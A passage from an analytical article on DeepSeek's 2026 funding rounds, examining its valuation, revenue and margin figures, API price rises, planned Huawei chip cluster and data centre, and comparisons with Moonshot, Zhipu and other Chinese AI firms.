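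Fees raise the target further for anyone investing through a feeder fund. Perfect World's filings do not give Monolith's charges, so this example assumes a common arrangement of 1% of the investment each year, paid in advance, and a fifth of the profit. If DeepSeek were worth 1,218 billion yuan after five years, the investor would earn about 11.6% a year instead of 15%. Earning the full 15% would require a valuation of about 1,440 billion yuan, before tax and further dilution.

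The June investors would break even at a much lower valuation, about 425 billion yuan, because they paid about 21,300 yuan per unit, compared with 30,400 in the second round. At any valuation between that and 605.5 billion, they could sell at a profit while the second-round investors still faced a loss. They may also be free to sell first. The Information attributes part of the recent falls in the shares of MiniMax and Zhipu to early investors selling once their lock-ups ended, according to 智东西. At DeepSeek, the two partnerships' stakes, about 24% of the present company, could become saleable within a few months of each other in 2029.

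## Why investors paid more, and whether the business supports it

By mid-July, DeepSeek was asking for a valuation of about 500 billion yuan, 42% above June's. Investors must initially have judged it on what they knew or expected then. August's price rises and September's revenue came too late to set the valuation, although they may have persuaded more investors to accept it.

### What investors said

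People close to the deal gave two explanations in July. Three of them told The Information that strong revenue growth was helping DeepSeek raise the money and plan a listing. One of Jiang's sources said investors who had missed the first round were eager to back a national AI champion.

Would-be investors who explained their thinking said little about revenue. Caijing followed one, whom it gave the pseudonym Tan Jia, who had spent more than four months seeking an allocation for a firm backed by a local government. Tan saw the price of an AI company as the price of an option, which no cash-flow model could calculate. Tan wanted a ticket for the ship that reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The founder of a leading venture firm told the magazine that DeepSeek's short-term sales mattered less than reaching AGI, and that China needed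 its own AGI. Another would-be investor thought the company should be worth a trillion yuan to start with.

None of these people is known to have got in, and the 31 partners in the register have not publicly explained the price.

To put numbers on the option argument, suppose DeepSeek would be worth 20 trillion yuan if it reached AGI and nothing otherwise. Ignoring the time before any payoff, a valuation of 500 billion yuan is fair if the chance of success is 2.5%, and June's 351 billion is fair if it is 1.75%. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to distinguish between the two, so the argument supports both valuations about equally well. It explains why investors would want to own DeepSeek, but not why they should pay 42% more than in June.

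### Growth from a low base

DeepSeek's revenue was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July 2026, roughly ten times its 2025 total, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. Nearly all of it comes from customers who pay to use DeepSeek's models in their own software through its API (application programming interface). The chatbot is free and carries no advertising.

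张's headline, *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, calls DeepSeek's revenue increase year-on-year growth, but it compares seven months of 2026 with all twelve of 2025. Revenue averaged about 68 million yuan a month in 2026 and 4 million in 2025, about a seventeenfold increase.

The same slip makes the losses look better than they were. 张 says the net loss narrowed from 935 million yuan in 2025 to 715 million in the first seven months of 2026, but the average monthly loss grew from 78 million to 102 million.

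DeepSeek's revenue growth could justify a 42% higher share price within weeks. Sacra estimates that the company's annualised revenue was $12 million at the end of 2025, or $1 million a month. To bring in a total of $70.7 million over the next seven months, growing at a steady rate, monthly revenue had to rise by about 60% each month, more than the entire increase in the share price.

The weakness of this argument is the low base. A company earning $1 million a month can grow 60% in a month by adding $600,000 of new business. At $40 million a month, it needs to add $24 million to grow at the same rate, and $38 million the month after that.

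Use of DeepSeek's models also grew on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Sacra reports that weekly use there rose from 0.31 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in early January to 10.5 trillion in the last week of July, about 34 times as much, and to 17.3 trillion a week later.

DeepSeek doesn't earn money from all of this, because other companies can run its published models and charge for them. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* reports that on one day in September, outside services handled about 75% of OpenRouter's traffic for GLM-5, a model from DeepSeek's rival Zhipu. There is no comparable figure for DeepSeek. 虎嗅 argued in July that free models draw away paying users and that customers who run a model on their own machines have little tying them to its maker.

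### The price rises

New API prices took effect on 17 August, with lower rates during off-peak hours. The table shows prices per million tokens, with yuan figures from 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) and dollar figures from 张.

| Model and type of use | Old price | New peak price | New off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.02 yuan | 0.1 yuan | 0.05 yuan |
| V4-Flash, new input | 1 yuan | 3 yuan | 1.5 yuan |
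| V4-Flash, output | 2 yuan | 9 yuan | 4.5 yuan |
| V4-Pro, output | $0.87 | $3.96 | $1.98 |

In September, Liang told investors that prices had risen to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their old level and that no customers had left, according to 张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. The low and high ends of that range match the increases in V4-Pro's off-peak and peak output prices, but some V4-Flash prices rose less.

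DeepSeek's price increase mostly reversed a steep cut from a few months earlier, so keeping customers after it is weaker evidence of pricing power than it would normally be. *DeepSeek融资，改写所有人的估值* (董, 2026) listed V4-Pro's output at 24 yuan in May, and IT Juzi, a Chinese company that tracks start-up funding, mentioned a 75% price cut in June. That cut would leave 6 yuan, or about $0.88, which is the old price in the table. The new peak price of about 27 yuan is close to what DeepSeek charged in the spring, and the off-peak price is still well below that.

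董 had expected DeepSeek's low prices to stop the whole industry from charging more. Instead, DeepSeek raised its own prices, though they remained comparatively low. 张 puts the output price of Kimi K3, from rival Moonshot AI, at $15, nearly four times V4-Pro's peak price.

ChinaTechNews (2026) called the August announcement the second price rise in a row, but the first is hard to find in the published prices. V4-Pro's output still cost $0.87 on 7 August, according to *DeepSeek Harness负责人吐槽“融资材料”吹过头* (四月, 2026). DeepSeek may have announced an earlier rise without applying it to that model.

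### Whether the revenue figures agree

The Information reported annualised revenue of $400 million to $500 million in mid-July and $1 billion in late September. Sacra's $450 million for July is the midpoint of the first range, so it probably isn't separate evidence.

July's annualised revenue of $400 million to $500 million is only just compatible with the seven-month total of $70.7 million. It equals $33 million to $42 million a month. If DeepSeek earned that in July, it made about half of the total in that month and $29 million to $37 million in the previous six. That is possible, because DeepSeek released V4 in late April and use of its models rose sharply afterwards.

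But The Information published the figure on 14 July, before the month was half over. The figure cannot describe June, because June and July together would then have brought in at least $67 million, leaving less than $4 million for January to May. DeepSeek would have earned $5 million in those months even without growing. The figure therefore probably comes from a few strong days or weeks in early July. Or it may count customers' prepayments, which accountants record as revenue only when customers use their balance. Either way, $500 million seems to overstate the business in July.

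OpenRouter's usage count gives some support to the lower end of the range. Usage on that site grew 34-fold, and if revenue had grown as much from $12 million, it would have reached about $410 million by the end of July.

The jump to $1 billion seems to come mainly from the price rises. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* credits both the price rises and the models' continued popularity. But most prices had at least doubled, so revenue should have about doubled even with no increase in use. If paid use had also grown by the 65% that OpenRouter recorded in the first week of August, annualised revenue would have been well above $1 billion. Liang's statement that no customers left can be true even if some used the models less.

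All these figures come from unnamed sources, and the last one is based on what Liang told investors while asking them for money. The listing prospectus will have to include audited accounts.

### What the 82.9% margin leaves out

DeepSeek's API business reportedly had a gross margin of 82.9% from January to July. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, which for an API are mainly the costs of running the models to answer customers' requests. The figure is plausible, since a theoretical calculation DeepSeek published in March 2025, based on one day's traffic at full list prices, works out at about 84.5%.

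The company's overall margin was 44.6%, and its direct costs were 263 million yuan. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, serving paying customers cost about 81 million of that, and the other 182 million was probably the cost of running the free chatbot.

张 compares the 82.9% with 39% for OpenAI in the first quarter and an expected 63% for Anthropic in 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are margins for whole companies, so DeepSeek's 44.6% is the fairer comparison. That puts DeepSeek slightly ahead of OpenAI and well behind Anthropic, though companies differ in how they account for free users.

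Neither margin accounts for research, the training of new models or most salaries. These exclusions matter more for DeepSeek than for most software companies. Liang told investors that over 70% of its computing power goes into training, so the 82.9% margin leaves out the cost of most of the company's computing.

If DeepSeek had little other income, its revenue of 475 million yuan and loss of 715 million imply total costs of about 1.19 billion. Subtracting the 263 million of direct costs leaves about 927 million in omitted costs, or nearly two yuan for every yuan of revenue.

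DeepSeek's future costs will be higher because it also spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in those seven months, including rented servers and purchased chips. 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns that this spending cannot be used to calculate the loss. A company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it expects to use it, so at most about 1.2 billion of the 11 billion can have counted as a cost by July. Spread over five years, the remaining nearly 10 billion adds about 2 billion yuan a year to costs.

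Even so, DeepSeek may have been profitable in September. Annualised revenue of $1 billion is about 6.8 billion yuan. Running the models might cost 0.8 billion yuan a year at July's level of use. Other expenses might add 1.6 billion at the pace of the first seven months, and the new equipment another 2 billion. That would leave more than 2 billion yuan of profit before tax.

This is the best case for the business, but it holds only if DeepSeek stops expanding. If the company spent the 105.5 billion yuan from the second round on equipment with a five-year life, its annual costs would rise by about 21 billion yuan, three times September's annualised revenue.

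### Investors left over from June

DeepSeek took only about 31 billion yuan from outsiders in the first round, although Zhang said investors had been ready to put in more than 100 billion. The remaining 70 billion or so would have covered the second round's 50 billion yuan target, so DeepSeek could ask for a higher price with little risk that the round would fail.

Some of that demand was probably not real. An investor working for a state-backed fund approached nearly ten intermediaries while looking for an allocation, so the same money could have appeared on several lists. One company with a few dozen employees asked Tan to help it get more than 1 billion yuan of the round. Tan checked the company's proof of 3 billion yuan in assets with the bank and found that it was fake. An intermediary in Jiaxing marketed about 10 billion yuan of the first round that, according to Caijing's headline,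 did not exist.

The intermediaries' fees are weak evidence too, because the reported figures are only asking prices. The Jiaxing intermediary wanted 18% of the investment upfront, which Tan's firm refused, and 35% of any profit. A normal fund charges about 2% a year. In August, 四月 described a sales document for a 300 million yuan fund that charged 10% upfront to invest at the 500 billion valuation. A buyer who paid the 10% on top of the investment would in effect accept a valuation of 550 billion.

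The second round is better evidence, since outsiders put in 105.5 billion yuan at the higher price. That shows strong demand for the shares, but not that they are worth the price. Many of the investors had little to judge by, since DeepSeek had no business plan to show them. Caijing found that investors in popular AI companies sometimes copied one another's research reports to save time. If investors rely on one another's enthusiasm, having many of them may add little evidence of what a company is worth.

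Demand also doesn't explain why the price stopped at 500 billion, which may have looked cheap to buyers who would have paid more. An owner trying to get the highest price would have raised it. Liang sold more equity instead, perhaps because he wanted particular investors or because a moderate price makes a successful listing easier.

### The expected listing

In June, investors had reason to expect that they would have to hold their shares for the full five-year lock-up. By mid-July, they could hope to sell after about three years. For an investor who wants a 15% annual return, receiving the same sum two years earlier makes it worth 32% more today, which would account for most of the 42% increase. The 32% is an upper limit because DeepSeek would presumably grow during those two extra years.

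Share prices at the time also encouraged hopes that DeepSeek would list at a high valuation. In late June, Zhipu's market value was HK$1.1 trillion, about 1,300 times its 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan. 字母榜 reported this and asked in its headline whether DeepSeek could be far behind.

News of the listing plan and of the higher price came out in the same week, which is consistent with the plan having raised the price. There is little direct evidence that it did. The intermediary's August sales document listed three possible stock exchanges, so the intermediary thought a listing would help sell the shares, but no investor has been quoted as paying more because of it. Tan was willing to accept the full five years.

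Later swings in other Chinese technology companies' share prices had no visible effect on DeepSeek's valuation, which stayed at 500 billion yuan. The memory-chip maker CXMT rose 466% on its first day of trading in late July, and the robot maker Unitree rose 460% in August. By 20 October, Zhipu's shares were 84% below their June peak, as 动察Beating noted, and Unitree's were more than 60% below their peak.

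### A national champion

DeepSeek's status as a national champion could be worth money. State bodies might become customers, suppliers might give it priority for scarce chips, and the government might help if it ran short of cash. This status attracted some buyers. Caijing writes that ordinary investors found it hard to resist what the market called a national AI strategic platform.

Commentators have gone further, treating that status as the basis of the price. A June column on the technology site DoNews argued that investors had stopped asking how good DeepSeek's models were and begun asking whether China's AI industry could do without the company. In *藏在宇树、长鑫和寒武纪里的市值叙事秘密* (2026), the magazine China Entrepreneur similarly describes a "sovereign option" style of pricing for companies that China is thought to need. It adds that DeepSeek's story is still untested because the company publishes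 no quarterly results and its shares do not trade.

These accounts base their claim about motive largely on the high price, so using the price to prove the motive would be circular. They also explain why the price was high better than why it rose. DeepSeek was already a national champion in June, when the national AI fund became a shareholder. State investors supplied much more of the second round than of the first, but their money mostly increased the size of the round rather than the price. The largest of these investors emerged only in late October, long after DeepSeek had named its price.

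The status also has drawbacks. A government that wants AI to spread quickly may prefer cheap models to profitable ones. Close ties to the Chinese state could add to the distrust DeepSeek already faces abroad. Italy and South Korea have blocked or suspended its app over privacy, according to Sacra.

### From 614 times revenue to 74

Investors often compare young companies by dividing valuation by annual revenue. DeepSeek's ratio depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. The table shows the ratio for each figure, using a valuation of 500 billion yuan and an exchange rate of 6.77 yuan to the dollar.

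| Revenue figure | Per year (billion yuan) | Valuation divided by revenue | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July, scaled to 12 months | 0.81 | 614 | 26 August |
| Early July, annualised at $400 million | 2.7 | 185 | 14 July |
| Early July, annualised at $500 million | 3.4 | 148 | 14 July |
| September, annualised at $1 billion | 6.8 | 74 | 24 September |

The first figure is an average that weights January, when DeepSeek earned very little, the same as July. The annualised July figures depend on one good stretch lasting all year. September's does too, and it also includes the price rises. For a company growing this quickly, 614 is too harsh a measure, because it would be fair only if revenue fell back to its average for the first seven months.

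An investor negotiating in August could have known the July range and, with access to the accounts, the seven-month total. The $1 billion figure did not exist yet. But DeepSeek announced its price rises around 6 August, so an investor who expected customers to stay could have doubled July's revenue and calculated a multiple of 75 to 90. Anyone who signed in October had the September figure and still paid the July price.

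The pre-money valuation is the right one to compare with September's revenue, because the new investors' cash did not produce any of that revenue. Using the post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan gives a multiple of 89, which makes the business look more expensive than it is.

By one comparison with revenue, the second round was no more expensive than the first. In June IT Juzi cited a forecast that DeepSeek's annualised revenue would reach $700 million in 2026. The first round's $51.8 billion valuation was 74 times that forecast, and the second round's price was 74 times the revenue DeepSeek had reached by September. The match is partly luck, since one figure is a forecast and the other a result, but it suggests that revenue grew enough within about two months to support the higher price.

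IT Juzi thought that even June's price had outpaced the company's growth. It put OpenAI's valuation at about 34 times annualised revenue and Anthropic's at about 30, both less than half of DeepSeek's multiple. It thought investors felt they had to own a stake and had stopped weighing the risk. It pointed out that Amazon's shares fell more than 90% after the internet bubble burst, even though its backers were right about the company.

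Some academics doubt that such multiples work for AI companies at all. In DoNews' *2026年最荒谬IPO”背后，藏着AI科技股的估值裂缝* (2026), Chen Duan of the Central University of Finance and Economics argues that the multiples leave out a company's technical lead, its data and the value of government policy. Yang Chuan, a researcher at a Shanghai finance institute, compares investors to people measuring the same elephant by weight, height or tusk length. Yang concludes that when buyers have no common measure, prices can drift far from the value of the business and then fall sharply. Both were discussing AI and technology shares in general.

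### How much growth the price needs

A second-round investor who wants a 15% annual return needs DeepSeek to be worth about 921 billion yuan after three years. How much revenue that would take depends on the revenue multiple buyers will pay by then.

| Valuation divided by revenue in 2029 | Revenue needed (billion yuan) | Compared with September 2026 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 29.7 | 4.4 times | 64% |
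| 20 | 46.1 | 6.8 times | 89% |
| 10 | 92.1 | 13.6 times | 139% |

The first row uses the multiple that, according to DoNews, Anthropic hoped for in its own listing. The second row's multiple is slightly below Nvidia's. Multiples usually fall as growth slows, so the lower rows are more cautious.

Miao Tianyi, a partner at the investment firm Puzhuo Capital, told Caijing that the current valuations of Chinese AI companies already reflected nearly all of the next three to five years of rapid growth. Miao said the valuations would hold only if revenue kept at least doubling each year and the companies soon began to generate cash. If DeepSeek's revenue doubled every year, it would reach about 54 billion yuan by 2029, and the investor would earn the 15% if buyers then paid 17 times revenue. If growth slipped to 50% a year, revenue would be about 23 billion yuan, and buyers would have to pay 40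 times revenue for the investor to earn the same return.

Even the 54 billion yuan, about $8 billion, is a lot for this market. EconoTimes put the combined annual revenue of six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and ByteDance, at $11 billion in November. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $105 billion, so DeepSeek has room to grow abroad, where its low prices are an advantage.

Customers' own finances are another uncertainty. 虎嗅's *千亿All in，AI回报却为零* (2026) cites figures from the investment firm Apollo showing that venture-backed companies made up 80% of the top 1% of American corporate spenders on AI, but only 13% of those with typical spending. Sacra describes DeepSeek's paying customers as mostly cost-conscious start-ups, researchers and resellers. If venture funding became scarce, some of these customers would cut back quickly.

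DeepSeek could also earn revenue by selling subscriptions to its chatbot or putting advertisements in it, but it has not tried to. Liang told investors in September that increasing revenue was not a priority for now.

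## What the money must buy, and why the target doubled

If revenue is not a priority, investors' money has to pay for DeepSeek's expansion. The company has never published a budget, as 动察Beating points out, but the reported plans suggest most of the money will go to computing power.

### A gigawatt in Inner Mongolia

On 30 July, while the second round was paused, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to add about one gigawatt of computing capacity at Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometres from Beijing. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the report, *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), DeepSeek would build its own site and rent extra capacity from other companies. It wanted at least part of the capacity running by the end of 2027 or early 2028.

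Capacity in gigawatts measures how much power the chips and their cooling can draw, which limits how many chips can run. Drawing a full gigawatt all year would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. Ulanqab's average temperature of about 4°C lowers cooling costs, and Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) adds that land and electricity are cheaper there.

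Bloomberg described a one-gigawatt data centre as far larger than any a Chinese company was then running, though American companies were planning sites of three and five gigawatts. A week later, the green technology company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of two gigawatts.

The first figure for chips came in September. DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's most advanced AI chip, at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). They would use only part of the site's eventual capacity.

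A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the size and cost of Huawei's own campus in Inner Mongolia. Its figures imply that one building under construction there will draw 135 megawatts for about 76,000 chips of the same type. At that rate, 160,000 chips would draw about 284 megawatts, a little over a quarter of a gigawatt.

### The chip bill

In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for each 950DT, two people told Reuters. At 250,000 yuan each, 160,000 chips would cost 40 billion yuan, or 38% of the 105.5 billion raised. The price had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, so the same order would have cost between 27 billion and 33 billion yuan in July. Bloomberg put the summer's increase at about 60%, according to *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*.

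The 40 billion yuan leaves out the data centre's buildings, power supply, cooling and the network that connects the chips. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the new building on Huawei's campus costs about $5.1 billion, evidently including its chips. At that rate, a finished data centre with 160,000 chips would cost about $10.7 billion, or 72 billion yuan.

| Possible purchase | Cost (billion yuan) | Compared with the round | Basis |
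|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 Huawei chips | 4 | 4% | Reported first supply and price |
| 160,000 Huawei chips | 40 | 38% | Reported plan and price |
| The same 160,000 chips in a finished data centre | 72 | 68% | Estimate based on Huawei's campus |
| A full gigawatt with Huawei chips | 254 | 2.4 times | Estimate based on Huawei's campus |
| A full gigawatt with the best Nvidia chips | 335 | 3.2 times | General estimate by Nvidia's chief executive |

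The last row converts Jensen Huang's figure of about $50 billion per gigawatt, which Avdeev (2026) cites in *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии*. Avdeev also notes that Chinese data centres usually cost much less than American ones, but the lower cost is unlikely to hold for a site full of Nvidia's best chips, which cost several times more in China.

The two rounds together raised about 156.5 billion yuan, so DeepSeek cannot pay for a full gigawatt without more money. It can spread the cost by building in stages and renting part of the capacity, but investors should still expect it to sell more shares, in the planned listing or before it.

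DeepSeek needs far fewer than 160,000 chips to serve its present customers. In July, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimated that paying customers were using 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that about 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly handle this along with much of the work of refining models after initial training. The estimate leaves out the free chatbot, and use has grown since. Even so, an order ten times as large makes sense only if DeepSeek expects far more use or much larger models.

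### Two reasons for doubling the round

According to 智东西, The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled the round partway through because Nvidia hardware had become more expensive and because the company wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended and funding dried up.

Two people told The Information that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of the round. The August target of 50 billion yuan would buy about 3,330 of these servers at the old price and 2,630 at the new one.

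That increase is too small to explain the doubling. Buying 3,330 servers at the new price would cost about 63 billion yuan, 13 billion more than the August target, but DeepSeek raised 55.5 billion more than the target. Huawei's price rises don't explain it either. Even if DeepSeek had meant to spend the whole 50 billion on Huawei chips, a 60% increase would have raised the bill to 80 billion. At least 25 billion yuan of the extra money must be for something else, such as the reserve or a bigger data centre than DeepSeek had in mind in August.

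How long a reserve would last depends on how much DeepSeek builds. From January to July it spent about 11 billion yuan on infrastructure and lost another 0.7 billion, a combined rate of roughly 20 billion a year. At that pace, the second round alone would last about five years. If DeepSeek first spent 72 billion on a data centre for the Huawei chips, the remaining 33 billion would last less than two years.

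The two reasons for doubling the target also imply different ways of spending the money. DeepSeek should buy quickly if hardware prices keep rising, but hold on to cash if it expects a bust, because chips would probably become cheaper when rivals stopped buying. No report explains how it plans to divide the money.

The second reason is a little uncomfortable for investors, because a company that fears a fall in AI valuations has good reason to sell more shares before it happens, and DeepSeek sold twice as many as it had planned in August. Liang didn't necessarily think 500 billion yuan was too high, though. Investors were offering more than DeepSeek had asked for, and taking the money was sensible whether or not a bust was coming.

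### Limits on what money can buy

The United States bans the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, so buyers there depend on scarce unofficial supplies. This is probably the main reason a B300 server costs more than five times as much in China as in most other countries. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had used smuggled Nvidia chips to develop a model.

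Some of the recent price increase is worldwide. In *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, Ford and King (2026) reported in August that some of Nvidia's biggest customers faced price increases of more than 15% on many servers as memory costs rose. The Chinese price rose 27% over the round.

Memory is also the main limit on Huawei. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Three foreign companies dominate the market for advanced HBM, and Washington tightened controls on exports to China in December 2024. Chinese chipmakers have since turned increasingly to the grey market, where HBM typically costs several times as much as elsewhere, according to Reuters' sources.

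Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, including only about 320,000 950DTs. DeepSeek plans to order half that many 950DTs. 动察Beating reports that its initial allocation was about 16,000 chips, compared with more than 100,000 for each of the big internet companies. DeepSeek could offer Huawei more money to move up the queue, but any extra chips it received this year would mostly come out of other customers' orders.

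During the first round, Liang told investors that computing resources were the biggest gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals, according to minutes seen by Yicai (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). In the purported transcript that circulated in July, Liang says that nearly all the machines DeepSeek expected to buy in the coming months were Nvidia's, and that spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an outstanding result for its purchasing team. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but the 11 billion yuan it reportedly spent by July is close to that pace. On this evidence, DeepSeek was already short of chips rather than cash before the second round began.

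Liang also estimated that four Huawei chips did the work of one Nvidia chip and that Huawei's chips were two years behind Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested the four-to-one ratio and found it reasonable for running finished models, but they estimate that DeepSeek would need eight to ten Huawei chips to replace one Nvidia chip for training the most advanced models.

These ratios help explain why DeepSeek would want both kinds of chip. An eight-chip B300 server costs 19 million yuan, or about 2.4 million per chip. The four Huawei chips needed to match one B300 at answering users' requests cost about 1 million yuan, so Huawei is much cheaper for that work. The eight to ten needed to match it at training cost 2 million to 2.5 million yuan, which removes the saving, especially as the Huawei price doesn't include a server.

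In September DeepSeek reportedly had no plans to train models on the 160,000 Huawei chips, but by October 动察Beating was reporting that it might begin pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, on the 950DT as early as the end of the year. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think 50,000 to 100,000 such chips could support most of the work on a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, if the developer had them for much of a year. The planned cluster would be large enough, but DeepSeek would have to take many of the chips away from serving customers.

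### Investors with ties to suppliers

Several new investors are connected to what DeepSeek lacks. The memory maker CXMT shares its chairman with GigaDevice. It has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, and plans to expand production in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Another investor is a fund linked to SMIC, which Epoch AI expects to make most of the processors for Huawei's 950 series.

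This could help DeepSeek only indirectly, because DeepSeek buys finished chips. CXMT or SMIC would have to supply more to Huawei, and Huawei would have to pass the extra chips on to DeepSeek. No report describes such an arrangement. ByteDance, which owns no part of DeepSeek, has secured memory more directly by signing a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT. Tencent also has a long-term agreement with CXMT, but nothing suggests that it covers DeepSeek.

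The case that the investors will help with power and data centres also rests mostly on what they could do. CATL makes batteries that could store electricity for a large site. China Mobile, one of the two phone carriers among the investors, already favours Ulanqab for data centres, so it might rent capacity to DeepSeek. But no contract between DeepSeek and any of these companies is publicly known.

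The best evidence that DeepSeek's chip supply is improving comes from its relationship with Huawei, which is not among the 31 partners. 动察Beating reports that Huawei engineers have long been working in DeepSeek's offices and using its needs to inform the design of future chips. Huawei reportedly also intends to reserve most of the first batch of its next chip, the 960DT, for DeepSeek in early 2027. If that happens, DeepSeek will have gained priority as a useful customer, without selling Huawei any shares.

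### Keeping staff

Options help DeepSeek keep its researchers without spending money from the round. The 42% rise in the share price takes the paper value of the employees' 5% pool from about 17.5 billion yuan to about 25 billion.

Employees' actual gains may be much smaller. The options' purchase price is not public, but if staff can buy at June's price, their profit so far is only the increase since then, about 7.5 billion yuan for the whole pool. They also need a listing or another buyer before they can turn shares into cash, while a rival can offer higher pay immediately.

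DeepSeek could match some of those offers from the new money. Its costs apart from running the models came to about 0.9 billion yuan in the first seven months, a rate of 1.6 billion a year. Salaries can be only part of that, so even doubling everyone's pay would probably cost less than 2% of the round each year.

### The stake in Unitree

In August, DeepSeek invested 140.8 million yuan in Unitree's Shanghai share offering, only 0.13% of what the second round later raised. *DeepSeek made AI cheap. Now it is raising $8bn and buying robots* (Dina, 2026) reports that this bought 2.31% of the shares set aside for strategic investors, which is a smaller percentage of Unitree as a whole. DeepSeek cannot sell its shares for 36 months, until about August 2029. The two companies also agreed to develop AI models for humanoid robots together, which may matter more to DeepSeek than any profit on the shares.

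## How the round compares with funding for other Chinese AI companies

In early September, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) compared three Chinese model developers by value: DeepSeek at about $74 billion, Zhipu at $66 billion and Moonshot AI at $50 billion. By 20 October, Zhipu was worth about $30 billion, while the other two figures had barely moved. Zhipu's shares trade in Hong Kong, so its value changes daily. The values of DeepSeek and Moonshot were based on prices they had set for private investors, which stay the same until the next round even if the stock market falls.

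A fair comparison uses a single currency and dates as close together as possible, and keeps private valuations separate from stock-market values. The $45.2 billion in the headline of ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), for example, is in Singapore dollars and equals US$35 billion. A fair comparison also matches pre-money valuations with each other. DeepSeek's post-money valuation of about $90 billion is 1.8 times Moonshot's pre-money valuation of $50 billion, but DeepSeek's pre-money valuation is only 1.5 times as high.

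### Five companies in late 2026

The table uses exchange rates of 6.7 yuan and 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, so DeepSeek's 500 billion yuan valuation appears as $75 billion rather than the August figure of $74 billion.

| Company | Latest money raised | Value | Revenue | Main investors | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Private companies* | | | | | |
| DeepSeek | $15.7 billion, October | $75 billion pre-money | About $1 billion annualised, September | Tencent, CATL, China Mobile, CITIC Securities | Preparing for the STAR Market |
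| Moonshot AI | Undisclosed sum, reported complete in October | About $50 billion, probably pre-money | Over $300 million annualised, June | Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital, HSG, Meituan, China Mobile | Planned for Hong Kong in early 2027 |
| StepFun | Nearly $2.5 billion, May | Up to $12 billion, proposed in June | $180 million, forecast for 2026 | Tencent, Huaqin, ZTE, Hong Kong Investment Corporation | Hong Kong plan paused in December |
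| *Listed companies* | | | | | |
| Zhipu | About $5 billion in shares and convertible bonds, September | $30 billion, 20 October | $108 million in 2025 | JSC International, WT Asset Management (both at listing) | Hong Kong since January |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong listing, January | About $12 billion, 9 July | – | Alibaba, Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, Boyu Capital (all at listing) | Hong Kong since January |

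The revenue column can't be used to rank the companies because it mixes annualised figures, a forecast and last year's total. MiniMax's value is the oldest entry, from the day in July when many of its shareholders became free to sell, and its share price may have changed a lot since.

### Moonshot, the nearest private rival

Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models and, like DeepSeek, publishes their weights. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, reported in June that Moonshot was on its third funding round in half a year and was seeking a $30 billion valuation. The sevenfold rise implies that it was valued at about $4.3 billion around the end of 2025.

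By the end of June, Moonshot had closed a round at $20 billion and begun another at $31.5 billion pre-money, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*. The second round closed early, in late July, raising more than $3.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $35 billion. 澎湃新闻's *月之暗面完成超35亿美元F轮融资* reported that Moonshot immediately opened its last private round at $50 billion pre-money.

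Moonshot's step from $35 billion post-money to $50 billion pre-money is a 43% rise in its share price. DeepSeek's share price rose 42% between its two rounds, and both companies asked for the increase in July. An obvious reason for Moonshot's increase is K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world, which it released on 16 July. Within two days, users' requests nearly filled Moonshot's servers, and on 19 July it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions to keep capacity for existing customers. But K3 can't explain DeepSeek's increase, which was reported on 14 July, before K3 came out. DeepSeek's own revenue may also have mattered, but investors were probably willing to pay more for Chinese model developers in general that month.

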